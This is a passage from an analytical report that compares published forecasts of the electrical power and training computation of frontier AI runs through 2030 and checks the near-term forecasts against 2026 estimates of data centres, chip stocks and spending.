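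The 5×10^29 FLOP figure does not quite match EPRI's middle forecast of 9 GW, because EPRI's power curve starts well below Grok 3's 150 MW. At EPRI's middle growth rates, starting from Grok 3's 150 MW, a successor would need about 17 GW at the start of 2030, and a 9 GW run would perform closer to 3×10^29 FLOP (own arithmetic).

This mismatch is one reason EPRI's row has no chip counts. If efficiency improved from the H100's 1.5 kilowatts per chip at EPRI's lower rate of 33% a year, nine gigawatts would run about 25 million H100-equivalents. But 5×10^29 FLOP over 200 days, at 35% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, would take 86 million (own arithmetic). The gap comes partly from the different starting points and partly from the switch to 8-bit numbers, which EPRI includes in only one of its efficiency scenarios.

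A single run may also be unable to get so many chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing while it is under way, and that installed computing grows 2.3-fold a year. If each year runs lengthened by 15% and their computation grew 4.2-fold, the largest run would occupy nearly a fifth of the world's AI chips by early 2030 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI says the share has room to rise, which is true at 2.5%, but reaching a fifth would require one developer to outbid almost everyone else and then put most of its other work aside.

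### Extending Anthropic and AI 2027

Anthropic's figures rise 2.5-fold, from 2 GW in 2027 to 5 GW in 2028. Two more years of growth at that rate would give 31 GW in 2030. Very little supports this number, since the growth rate comes from only two figures and Anthropic made both conditional on energy policy. If power instead grew about 1.5-fold a year between 2028 and 2030, as Nesov expects, the 5 GW would become only 12 GW (own arithmetic).

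Anthropic doesn't specify the chips or the length of the run, so its row has no FLOP figure. Under Nesov's assumptions for 2028, a training run at a 5 GW data centre would use roughly 2.5×10^28 FLOP (this report's calculation), which is close to the other forecasts for that year.

Dean's forecast stops at the end of 2027. He expects chip production to grow more slowly after that, which would make each year's output about 1.7 times the previous year's. The table below extends his model at that rate. Like Dean, it retires chips after four years. It also assumes that the leading company still has 20% of the world's chips and uses 20% of those for training, as in late 2027. Watts per H100-equivalent fall by a factor of 1.26 each year, a rate Dean takes from Epoch AI.

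| End of year (own arithmetic after 2027) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, in H100-equivalents | 60 million | 101 million | 171 million | 288 million |
| World stock | 100 million | 193 million | 354 million | 620 million |
| Leading company's fleet | 20 million | 39 million | 71 million | 124 million |
| One training run | 4 million | 8 million | 14 million | 25 million |
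| Watts per H100-equivalent | 550 | 437 | 346 | 275 |
| Power of the run | 2.2 GW | 3.4 GW | 4.9 GW | 6.8 GW |

The 2.2 GW for 2027 is higher than the figure in the main table because it is for the last day of the year, when the fleet is largest. By the end of 2030, the company's fleet needs about 34 GW and exceeds 100 million H100-equivalents, the number Aschenbrenner expects in a single cluster. Nesov expects a leading company to have 40 GW at that point, so the two fleet forecasts are close.

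The result for one run is much less certain. It depends on the 20% share for training, which comes from the AI 2027 scenario. At the 40% that Dean assumes for 2024 to 2026, the run would need 14 GW. The result depends just as much on the chip supply. The extension above gives about 170 GW for the world's AI chips in 2030, but the spreadsheet behind Dean's model gives 435 GW, according to Europe 2031. At 435 GW, a run with the same 4% of the world's capacity would need 17 GW (own arithmetic).

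The FLOP estimates for 2028 and 2030 are ranges because Dean's training periods vary so much. The lower end is based on 100 days of training at 35% utilisation, and the upper end on a full year, as for Agent-2, at Dean's utilisation of 30%.

Nesov estimates that a gigawatt runs about 800,000 Blackwell dies. Each is worth 1.25 H100s, which makes 1 million H100-equivalents. For 2030 he expects 580,000 Rubin dies per gigawatt, each about twice as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers, so 7 GW comes to 8 million H100-equivalents. The same chips would count as 18 million (own arithmetic) if rated by their 8-bit speed, because Rubin is unusually fast with 8-bit numbers.

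### Where the forecasts agree

The forecasts agree much more closely on computation than on power. For 2028, Situational Awareness, EPRI and Nesov all come out at 2–3×10^28 FLOP, although their power figures range from 1 to 10 GW. For 2030, the forecasts differ by a factor of six in computation (0.8–5×10^29 FLOP) and a factor of 25 in power (4–100 GW).

That comparison somewhat overstates how much more closely the forecasts agree on computation than on power, because it uses EPRI's full range for power but only its middle value for computation. With EPRI's middle value of 9 GW, the power forecasts still differ 14-fold, from 7 to 100 GW. The contrast is clearest between EPRI and Situational Awareness. EPRI's growth rate implies more computation than Aschenbrenner's cluster would perform in 100 days, yet EPRI expects the run to need about a tenth of the power.

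The dates also differ. EPRI's figures are for the start of 2030, Aschenbrenner's are for about the middle of the year if his two-year steps run from August 2022, and the extension of Dean's model is for the end. At the start of 2030, Aschenbrenner's forecast would be about 1.5×10^29 FLOP and Dean's 0.4–1.3×10^29, which widens the spread to about 12-fold. Nesov's figure counts 8-bit operations, and with 16-bit numbers the same run would total only about 2.5×10^28 (own arithmetic). The forecasters agree on computation to within roughly a factor of ten, and to within a few-fold with generous allowances for differences in run length and number format.

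They also agree that a training run will need at least a gigawatt by 2028. EPRI is the most cautious, at 1–2 GW, and RAND expected up to 1 GW at one location. The company in Dean's forecast passes a gigawatt with Agent-2, which it starts training in 2026. For 2028, they agree only on the minimum size, since the highest forecast is ten times the lowest.

For the next few years, most of them expect the power of the largest run to grow two- to threefold a year.

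| Source | Growth in power a year |
|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2022–2030 | 3.2-fold |
| Anthropic, 2027–2028 | 2.5-fold |
| EPRI, 2025–2030 | 2.2- to 2.9-fold |
| Nesov, 2026–2028 | 3.2-fold (own arithmetic) |
| Nesov, 2028–2030 | 1.5-fold (own arithmetic) |
| Dean's model, extended from 2027 to 2030 | 1.5-fold (own arithmetic) |

*AI in 2030* expects the power needs of frontier AI, including inference, to grow 2.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has been growing at a similar pace. The forecasts agree less after 2028. Nesov's forecast and the extension of Dean's model, which both depend on how many chips manufacturers can supply, slow to about 1.5-fold a year, while EPRI and Aschenbrenner continue a historical trend. Even "two- to threefold" is a wide range, because five years of doubling is a 32-fold increase and five years of tripling is a 243-fold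 one.

### How independent the forecasts are

Most of the five groups draw on Epoch AI's trend data, SemiAnalysis's figures, or both, so their similar results are weaker evidence than if each had made its own measurements.

| Forecast | Taken from Epoch AI | Taken from SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Growth in training computation; past gains in FLOP per dollar | Number of chips used for GPT-4; watts per H100 |
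| Dean | Growth in chip performance and in power efficiency; a check on who owned chips in early 2024 | – |
| Anthropic | RAND's industry total, which uses Epoch AI's growth rate | Industry totals for 2028 |
| EPRI | Nearly everything, since Epoch AI prepared the white paper | Watts per H100; overhead of data centres; efficiency of Nvidia's B200 |
| Nesov | – | A company's capacity in 2026 and 2027; world capacity from 2028 to 2030 |

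SemiAnalysis's data also went into Epoch AI's 2024 study. Epoch AI estimated that American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW and checked this against SemiAnalysis's figures for North America, which were 36 GW at the end of 2023 and an expected 48 GW a year later. It also used SemiAnalysis's figure of 3 GW for AI data centres.

Several of these forecasts draw on the same estimate of chip growth. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that production of AI chips could grow by 30–100% a year, with 70% as the middle case. RAND used the 70% to project the power needs of the whole industry, and Anthropic cited RAND's result in support of its own 50 GW for the United States. EPRI's white paper then listed growth at RAND's rate among several ways to forecast AI capacity, and noted that the methods give broadly similar results. The white paper discloses where the 70% came from, but a reader who treats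 RAND and Epoch AI as independent sources on chip growth counts one estimate twice.

Forecasts that share a growth rate can still reach different totals. Growth of 70% a year from EPRI's starting point of 10 GW in 2025 leads to 140 GW worldwide in 2030, while RAND forecast 327 GW.

EPRI describes its list of planned data centres as "independent evidence" for its forecast. Most of the list is independent, since it consists of sites that companies are building or have announced, but Anthropic's 5 GW cluster was itself only a forecast. The 4–16 GW range repeated in Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* is not independent evidence either, because that article summarises the white paper.

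Several of the forecasts also share contributors. Konstantin Pilz led both the RAND report and *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which he wrote with Epoch AI staff. Dean thanks him in the acknowledgements of the *Compute Forecast*.

Shared data are a serious problem only if they are wrong or if the future departs from them. Situational Awareness and Nesov both start from unofficial estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. An error in those estimates would hardly affect Nesov, who estimates later capacity separately, but it would change every row of the table in Situational Awareness.

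The growth rate of training computation is a bigger worry, because Epoch AI's own estimates lead to quite different totals for 2030. Aschenbrenner took a rate of about 3.2-fold a year from Epoch AI's work, EPRI uses 4.2-fold, and Epoch AI now reports fivefold growth a year since 2020. Five years of fivefold growth from Grok 3 would give 1.3×10^30 FLOP, two and a half times the figure in the table (own arithmetic).

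Situational Awareness and EPRI both extend Epoch AI's history of training runs, so their forecasts of computation are best treated as two versions of one forecast. Nesov and Dean instead reason from the supply of chips. Nesov relies on Nvidia's plans and SemiAnalysis's capacity estimates, while Dean relies on manufacturers' plans for packaging and memory. Their models suggest roughly 10^29 FLOP in early 2030, several times less than the trend in EPRI's row. The forecast of gigawatt runs by 2028 has broader support, because past training runs, chip supply and one developer's plans all point to it.

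## Which assumptions produce the gaps

Aschenbrenner's forecast of 100 GW for 2030 is about 9 or 11 times EPRI's middle forecast, depending on which of EPRI's starting levels is used. EPRI's main text starts from a rounded 100 MW, which leads to 11 GW in 2030, while its appendix starts from 80 MW, which leads to 9 GW. The causes of the gap are the same in both cases.

### From 11 GW to 100 GW

Both forecasts amount to a level of power at the start of 2025 followed by five years of growth, so the gap between them splits into four factors. The last column shows what Aschenbrenner's 100 GW would have been if he had used EPRI's value for that row's input and kept his own for the rest.

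| Input (effects are own arithmetic) | Situational Awareness | EPRI, middle value | Effect on the gap | 100 GW becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the start of 2025 | 316 MW | 100 MW | 316 ÷ 100 = 3.2 | 32 GW |
| Growth in hardware efficiency | none | 42.5% a year | 1.425^5 = 5.9 | 17 GW |
| Growth in run length | none | 15% a year | 1.15^5 = 2.0 | 50 GW |
| Growth in computation | 3.16-fold a year | 4.2-fold a year | (4.2 ÷ 3.16)^5 = 4.1, in the other direction | 413 GW |

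3.2 × 5.9 × 2.0 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 9

The geometric mean of Aschenbrenner's 100 MW for 2024 and 1 GW for 2026 is 316 MW, close to the 300 MW that EPRI lists for xAI's Colossus site in May 2025. His figures imply too many chips (316,000 H100-equivalents, when the site had 200,000) and too little power per chip, and the two errors nearly cancel. Grok 3 had trained on only 150 MW at the same site, and EPRI's trend line starts below that.

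Assumptions about efficiency are the largest source of the gaps. Of the 5.9-fold gain that EPRI expects, better hardware at 33% a year contributes 4.2-fold and the possible switch to 8-bit numbers contributes 1.4-fold (own arithmetic). Aschenbrenner reasonably argues that the gains from lower precision and from specialising chips for AI will run out. But EPRI notes that computers in general have become about 30% more efficient each year since 2000, down from 55% a year in the preceding half-century. It also cites an estimate that processors could improve another 50- to 1,000-fold before they reach the limits of current technology. At 50% a year, even a 50-fold improvement would take about ten years. An assumption of zero improvement until 2030 is therefore very hard to defend.

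His argument about cooling and networking doesn't justify it either, because a faster chip spreads the same overhead over more computation. With servers and networking included, Nvidia's GB200 improves on the H100 by about as much as EPRI's lower efficiency value implies.

Assumptions about run length matter less. If runs lengthen by 15% a year, a 100-day run becomes a 200-day run by 2030, so a cluster half the size can do the same work. Aschenbrenner's method does not account for longer runs.

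The assumed growth in computation narrows the gap, because Aschenbrenner's rate is lower than EPRI's (3.16-fold a year against 4.2-fold). With EPRI's rate and no gains in efficiency or run length, his cluster would need 413 GW, nearly a third of all American generating capacity. With his rate and the rest of EPRI's inputs, the largest run would need only 2.7 GW (own arithmetic). If his 100 GW is too high, the cause is therefore in his other inputs, not in how fast he expected AI to scale.

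### The trillion-dollar cluster with better chips

Aschenbrenner's 100 million H100-equivalents can be kept while correcting only their power. Situational Awareness cites 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 in 2024, so the cluster would have needed 140 GW with the chips of that year. Six years of improvement at the 26–40% a year that EPRI reports for AI chips gives:

140 GW ÷ 1.26^6 ≈ 35 GW

140 GW ÷ 1.40^6 ≈ 19 GW

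The cluster would therefore need roughly 19–35 GW (own arithmetic). At these rates, the 1 kilowatt in Aschenbrenner's table is about right for 2025, but he mistakenly keeps the same figure through 2030.

The correction also removes the conflict between his power and cost estimates. At Epoch AI's $30 billion per gigawatt, 19–35 GW of hardware costs between $560 billion and $1.05 trillion (own arithmetic), and he expected a cost of over $1 trillion. His chip count and budget are therefore roughly consistent, but his 100 GW figure doesn't fit either of them.

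Extending Dean's forecast gives 275 watts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2030, or 28 GW for 100 million, which is in the middle of the range. Nesov expects developers to train on Nvidia's Rubin chips in 2030. At his ratings, 100 million H100-equivalents of Rubin chips would need 86 GW with 16-bit numbers or 39 GW with 8-bit numbers, both before cooling (all own arithmetic). The lower power therefore depends partly on developers training in 8-bit or having newer chips than Rubin by then.

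Companies could still use better chips to do more computation with the same power, as Aschenbrenner answers. But 100 GW would then run 290 to 540 million H100-equivalents and cost about $3 trillion (own arithmetic). This answer therefore assumes that someone would triple the budget, and the assumption that chips will stop improving was meant to be much weaker than that.

### A gap of one to two years in 2028

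Anthropic's 5 GW for 2028 is 2.5 to 5 times EPRI's 1–2 GW. Their growth rates are almost the same, since Anthropic's figures rise 2.5-fold from 2027 to 2028 and EPRI's middle value is 2.56-fold a year. The disagreement is about how far along the curve the industry will be, and dividing logarithms converts it into time:

log(5 ÷ 2) ÷ log(2.56) ≈ 1.0 year

log(5 ÷ 1) ÷ log(2.56) ≈ 1.7 years

EPRI's middle forecast reaches 5 GW in late February 2029 if it starts from 100 MW, or in late May 2029 if it starts from 80 MW. Anthropic's figures of 2 GW for 2027 and 5 GW for 2028 are both 1.2 to 1.4 years ahead of that forecast, counted from the start of each year (own arithmetic).

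Some of this lead comes from when in 2028 each forecast applies. EPRI's 1–2 GW is for the start of the year, while Anthropic gives only the year. Extending EPRI's growth rates from its 80 MW baseline to the end of 2028 gives 1.9 to 5.7 GW (own arithmetic), so a 5 GW run in December would fall within that range.

### Dating a run by its release

EPRI fits its trend to published models and acknowledges that its data therefore lag the start of current training runs by at least several months. It places GPT-4's training in early 2023, close to the model's release in March, although Situational Awareness cites OpenAI's report that training finished in August 2022. Similarly, xAI had the first 100,000 chips at Colossus running in early September 2024 and released Grok 3 more than five months later.

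If power grows 2.56-fold a year, a lag of five and a half to seven months makes the estimate for a given date too low by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Correcting for the lag would raise EPRI's middle figure for the start of 2030 from 11 GW to 17–19 GW (own arithmetic). An electricity company should plan for the corrected range, because the cluster draws power before the developer releases the model.

The same lag explains much of the gap between Anthropic's forecast and EPRI's. If Anthropic opened a 5 GW data centre in autumn 2028 and released a model trained there about six months later, EPRI's method would date the training run to spring 2029, when EPRI's middle forecast reaches 5 GW. The two forecasts are then compatible, provided that Anthropic's condition on energy policy holds and one run uses the site's full capacity.

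The gap between Aschenbrenner and EPRI also depends on dates. If his two-year steps run from August 2022, his cluster needs 158 MW at the start of 2025 and 50 GW at the start of 2030. Correcting EPRI for the release lag puts its starting level at 154–173 MW, close to his. Dating could therefore explain the whole 3.2-fold difference in starting levels, and the gap in 2030 would shrink from ninefold to about threefold (all own arithmetic). His "about 2030" is too approximate to support that much precision, but the calculation suggests that the two disagree little about the size of the clusters that existed when EPRI wrote.

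### One run or a whole fleet

The 2030 figure is four or five times as large if it covers a company's whole fleet instead of its largest training run. In Nesov's forecast, the leading company has 28 GW when it starts its 7 GW run, and the extension of Dean's model gives a 34 GW fleet and a 6.8 GW run.

EPRI and Aschenbrenner both distinguish between the two, but Aschenbrenner's cluster falls between them because the company also needs it for experiments and other models. If the flagship run used half of the 19–35 GW cluster at any one time, it would need about 9–18 GW (own arithmetic), close to the upper half of EPRI's 4–16 GW range.

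### What share one run gets

Forecasts that start from a company's capacity must assume what share goes to one run, and these assumptions differ widely. Dean assigns 20% of the fleet at the end of 2027 to all training runs combined, Nesov assigns between a quarter and a third to one pretraining run in most years, and Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study assumed 80%.

Denain and Wu provide the best evidence. They estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of research spending on computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They match each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because companies spend the money months before a release. The OpenAI figure, from earlier work by Epoch AI, covers models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and excludes the trial runs used to prepare for them.

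MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose computation Denain and Wu had to estimate. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of their computation for final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Three companies are too few to establish the pattern. If it holds, the leading company would have one of the lowest shares, and the 2030 forecasts are about that company's runs.

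These are shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the operations is higher. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP (own arithmetic). Spending is the better guide for forecasting power, since a poorly used chip still takes up space in the data centre.

Published totals for "training" are misleading here because they can include much more than final training runs. According to a report that EPRI cites, OpenAI projected 2024 spending of $3 billion on training models, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing. The final runs cost only about $500 million, so most of the $3 billion must have paid for other work. Older disclosures are even less useful. In 2022 Facebook reported using 10% of its AI power for experiments, 20% for training and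 70% for inference, but that split may predate its work on very large language models.

More recent evidence points to a low share as well:

| Company and period | Research and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Leading laboratories, according to Patel in August 2026 | 60%, of which 10 points for training runs | 40% |

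The OpenAI split comes from Epoch AI, which adds that research took more than half in 2024. The Anthropic figures come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, and the percentages are this report's calculations. Press reports described the $4.1 billion as the cost of training models, but Epoch AI takes it to cover all research computing. The match with Patel's 60/40 split supports Epoch AI's interpretation.

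OpenAI's largest run did not grow with its budget. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that extra post-training improved its models, but scaling it further would have taken time, and the company was under pressure to release a model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6's run to be larger than GPT-4.5's, once OpenAI learned to use more computation in post-training.

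At Anthropic the typical share may be smaller still. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a statement by the company that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and often considerably less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 35% utilisation, the whole fleet would finish such a model in under three days:

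10^26 ÷ (1.19 million × 10^15 × 35%) ≈ 240,000 seconds, or 2.8 days

Over 100 days, the run would use about 3% of the fleet (own arithmetic). Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. He estimates 1.3×10^27 FLOP, in 8-bit numbers, for the biggest 2026 model, which would take about 18% of the same fleet for three months (own arithmetic). Patel's account of Mythos implies less than half of that.

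The evidence supports a share of 10–20% of a company's computing power for the largest run while it lasts. Nesov's quarter to a third looks like a forecast that companies will give one run a larger share than they do now. Nesov gives the leading company 28 GW before its 2030 run, of which 10% is 2.8 GW, 15% is 4.2 GW and 40% is 11 GW. A company of that size would have to put 40% of its computing power into one model to match EPRI's middle forecast. A 100 GW run at a 15% share would need a fleet of about 670 GW, far more than the 370 GW that Europe 2031 expects for the whole world in 2031 (all own arithmetic).

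### 8-bit numbers

EPRI's middle case includes only part of the doubling in efficiency that 8-bit training could bring. If developers stayed with 16-bit numbers, its 11 GW figure would rise to 16 GW. If they all switched to 8-bit and used the whole gain to save power, it would fall to 8 GW (our calculation).

The switch to 8-bit training had begun before EPRI's paper came out, with DeepSeek and Nvidia training models at least partly in 8-bit, but it was slow to spread. MiniMax-M2 was the only model in Denain and Wu's sample whose developer disclosed 8-bit training. The switch provides a one-time gain. Moving to 4-bit training might bring a similar gain, though with a greater risk of worse models, and none of the forecasts includes it.

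### Money, chips and power

The forecasters also disagree about what could stop the growth, and about whether a forecast should take account of it.

| Forecast | Money | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Revenue or governments will provide it | Factories can expand | Gas can provide it if policy allows |
| Anthropic | – | – | A condition of the forecast |
| EPRI | A risk outside the calculation | A risk outside the calculation | A risk outside the calculation |
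| Dean | Depends on fast progress in AI | Sets the growth rate | Little strain before 2028 |
| Nesov | – | Sets the growth rate from 2028 | – |

In the forecasts limited by chip supply, power growth slows to about 1.5-fold a year after 2028. If EPRI used that rate for two years instead of 2.56-fold a year, its middle figure for the start of 2030 would fall from 11 GW to 3.8 GW. At the same rate, Aschenbrenner's cluster would grow from 10 GW in 2028 to 23 GW in 2030, instead of 100 GW (own arithmetic).

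Money is the hardest of the three to judge. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, which finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. It also lists a June analysis, which finds that capital spending by five large technology companies is on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Both findings can be true because companies can borrow to cover the shortfall for a while.

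According to Epoch AI, once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the industry's chips, fourfold annual growth in their computing would require the industry's capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030 (own arithmetic), the same figure as in Aschenbrenner's investment table. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. EPRI's trend leaves out spending but is subject to the same limit, although a single training run can keep growing for longer than the total fleet of chips if it uses a rising share of them.

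Whether better chips save power or only add FLOP also depends on which limit binds. Real developers are probably closer to having a fixed budget or site in any given year, and closer to pursuing a computation target when they plan for the next year.

### The assumptions ranked

The table ranks the assumptions by how much they separate the published forecasts. The last column uses only values that still seem plausible, which changes the order considerably.

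| Assumption (own arithmetic) | Effect between published forecasts | Effect between plausible values |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | 5.9-fold (none or 42.5% a year) | 1.7-fold (26% or 40% a year) |
| One run or a whole fleet | 4- to 5-fold | – |
| Growth in computation, 2025–2030 | 4.1-fold (3.16- or 4.2-fold a year) | 4.7-fold (3.6- or 4.9-fold a year) |
| Share of a fleet for one run | 4-fold (20% or 80%) | 4-fold (10% or 40%) |
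| Starting level, including dates | 3.2-fold (316 or 100 MW) | 1.9-fold (150 or 80 MW) |
| Limits on supply after 2028 | 2.9-fold (2.56- or 1.5-fold a year) | 2.9-fold (the same) |
| Number format | 2-fold (16- or 8-bit) | 2-fold (the same) |
| Run length | 2-fold (none or 15% a year) | 1.5-fold (10% or 20% a year) |
| IT or facility power | up to 1.4-fold | – |

Hardware efficiency drops from the top of the list to near the bottom if we exclude forecasts in which chips stop improving, which nobody needs to take seriously. Confusion between a training run and a fleet disappears once forecasters specify which they mean. The most important remaining assumptions are then the growth of computation and the share of a fleet that one run uses, followed by limits on supply.

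These three are closely connected, because a run's power can grow faster than the company's fleet only if the run's share of the fleet rises. If the largest run uses 15% of a fleet's power at the start of 2028, and its power then grows 2.56-fold a year (EPRI's rate) while the fleet's grows 1.5-fold, its share would reach 44% at the start of 2030 and 75% a year later. By 2032 the run would need more power than the company had (own arithmetic).

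## How the forecasts' near-term figures compare with 2026

Situational Awareness, SemiAnalysis and Dean gave figures for 2025 or 2026 that outsiders can now check. The figures were close for chips and sites but too low for spending. The clear miss was Dean's forecast for the largest training run, at eight times the size of any run Epoch AI knows of.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast figure | Latest estimate | Result |
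|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | 1.5 million, 1.2 GW (a shared site) | Met |
| Dean | Largest run by February 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP | Eight times too high |
| Dean | World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 16 million in use, 20 million sold | Met |
| Dean | Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 10–15% of chips in use | Slightly low |
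| SemiAnalysis | World AI capacity, 2026 | 40 GW | 38–47 GW at the end of the year (own arithmetic) | Probably met |
| Situational Awareness | AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | $780 billion or more (own arithmetic) | Too low |
| Dean | AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | $780 billion or more (own arithmetic) | Too low |

### The largest site

Aschenbrenner expected a 1 GW cluster in about 2026, or in August 2026 if his two-year steps are counted from the end of GPT-4's training. Colossus 2 is the second Memphis data centre of xAI, which became SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site expanded to 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power in mid-June 2026, two months before that August date. Its estimated cost of $35.8 billion is within Aschenbrenner's "tens of billions". Epoch AI now puts the site at almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents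 and 1,246 MW.

Epoch AI infers many of its power figures from satellite images of cooling equipment. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures for Colossus 2 are probably more accurate than that, because SpaceX disclosed chip counts and power in its IPO filing.

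Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold a year (own arithmetic), almost exactly the rate in Aschenbrenner's table. The record for electrical power has grown only about 2.3-fold a year, because newer chips need less electricity for the same work. Aschenbrenner's 1 GW for 2026 was still right because his 2024 figure was too low, at 100 MW when Colossus needed about 150 MW. His constant one kilowatt per H100-equivalent also happens to fit this year's hardware, since Colossus 2 needs 0.85 kilowatts before cooling and up to 1.2 kilowatts with it (own arithmetic).

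A site of this size doesn't show that anyone has trained a model on a million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Cursor, a coding-software company that SpaceX acquired, and with Anthropic, which pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. Even when a cluster is connected, a developer may use only part of it. Meta was using a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its Llama 4 models by the end of 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Behemoth, used only 32,000, as Epoch AI notes.

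Aschenbrenner meant a cluster for one developer, though not necessarily for one run. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene now fits that description. It reached 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The campus has 824 MW of IT power, or 1.0 to 1.2 GW with cooling (own arithmetic).

### The largest run

Dean expected the leading company to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4×10^27 FLOP by February 2026. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from mid-2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is about half of Dean's figure for May 2025 and an eighth of the figure for February 2026.

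Such estimates can change a lot. In 2025 Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP and marked the figure as low-precision. *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces figures from Epoch AI's database, now lists GPT-4.5 at about 4×10^26 FLOP, about six times as much. It lists GPT-5, a later model, at only about 6×10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI may also have missed larger runs. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that companies publish models some time after training them, and that the database leaves out models they never reveal. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are likely to become public, but since early 2025 it has had little data on the compute used to train closed models. Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates about 1.3×10^27 FLOP for the largest pretraining run of 2026. Even that is a third of Dean's figure, and Nesov counts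 8-bit operations while Dean counts 16-bit ones.

The forecast may have been wrong mainly about timing. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 4×10^27 FLOP around October 2026, about eight months later than forecast (own arithmetic). No public estimate yet shows a run of that size.

A shortage of chips does not explain the miss. Dean's run would have needed about 650,000 H100-equivalents from July 2025 to February 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had roughly 1.35 million halfway through that period, so the run would have taken nearly half of them (own arithmetic). OpenAI would have had to give up much of its other research or serve fewer customers.

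In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Joshua You said the companies were instead putting a lot of their computing into experiments to find the best way to train. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a big run. Grok 4 was a reason for caution because xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

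Dean therefore overestimated the share of chips that a company would give to one model. He assumed that the leading company would use 40% of its fleet for a single run in 2025, but the evidence on spending supports 10–20%.

### The world's chips and who uses them

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 falls between Epoch AI's figures of 20 million sold and 16 million in use. Dean added up production, so the number sold is the fairer comparison, and his forecast was 10% below that.

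He was less accurate about individual companies. He expected xAI to spend $30 billion on servers in 2025 and add 1.3 million H100-equivalents, but its fleet grew by only about 430,000. He expected Google to add 2.2 million, while Epoch AI's estimates imply about 3.6 million. His figure of 1.6 million for Meta was close to the 1.5 million in Epoch AI's estimates (all differences are this report's own arithmetic). Google's extra chips more than made up for xAI's shortfall, which made his world total more accurate.

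Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing power each leading AI lab uses. For Google and Meta, the figures exclude chips that serve other parts of the business or outside customers.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8-fold |
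| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1-fold |

OpenAI's 1.74 million chips are 9% of those sold and 11% of those in use (our calculation). Dean had expected 9%, or 1.6 million. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so the laboratories' combined share rose, as he had forecast. DeepMind's place in the table is uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share of Google's AI computing within a wide range. Google has said that about half of that computing went to its cloud business in 2025, but not how much DeepMind used.

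Dean's forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 already looks low. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales for the whole of 2026 grow 2.5-fold, the number sold will reach about 53 million, a third more than Dean expected (own arithmetic).

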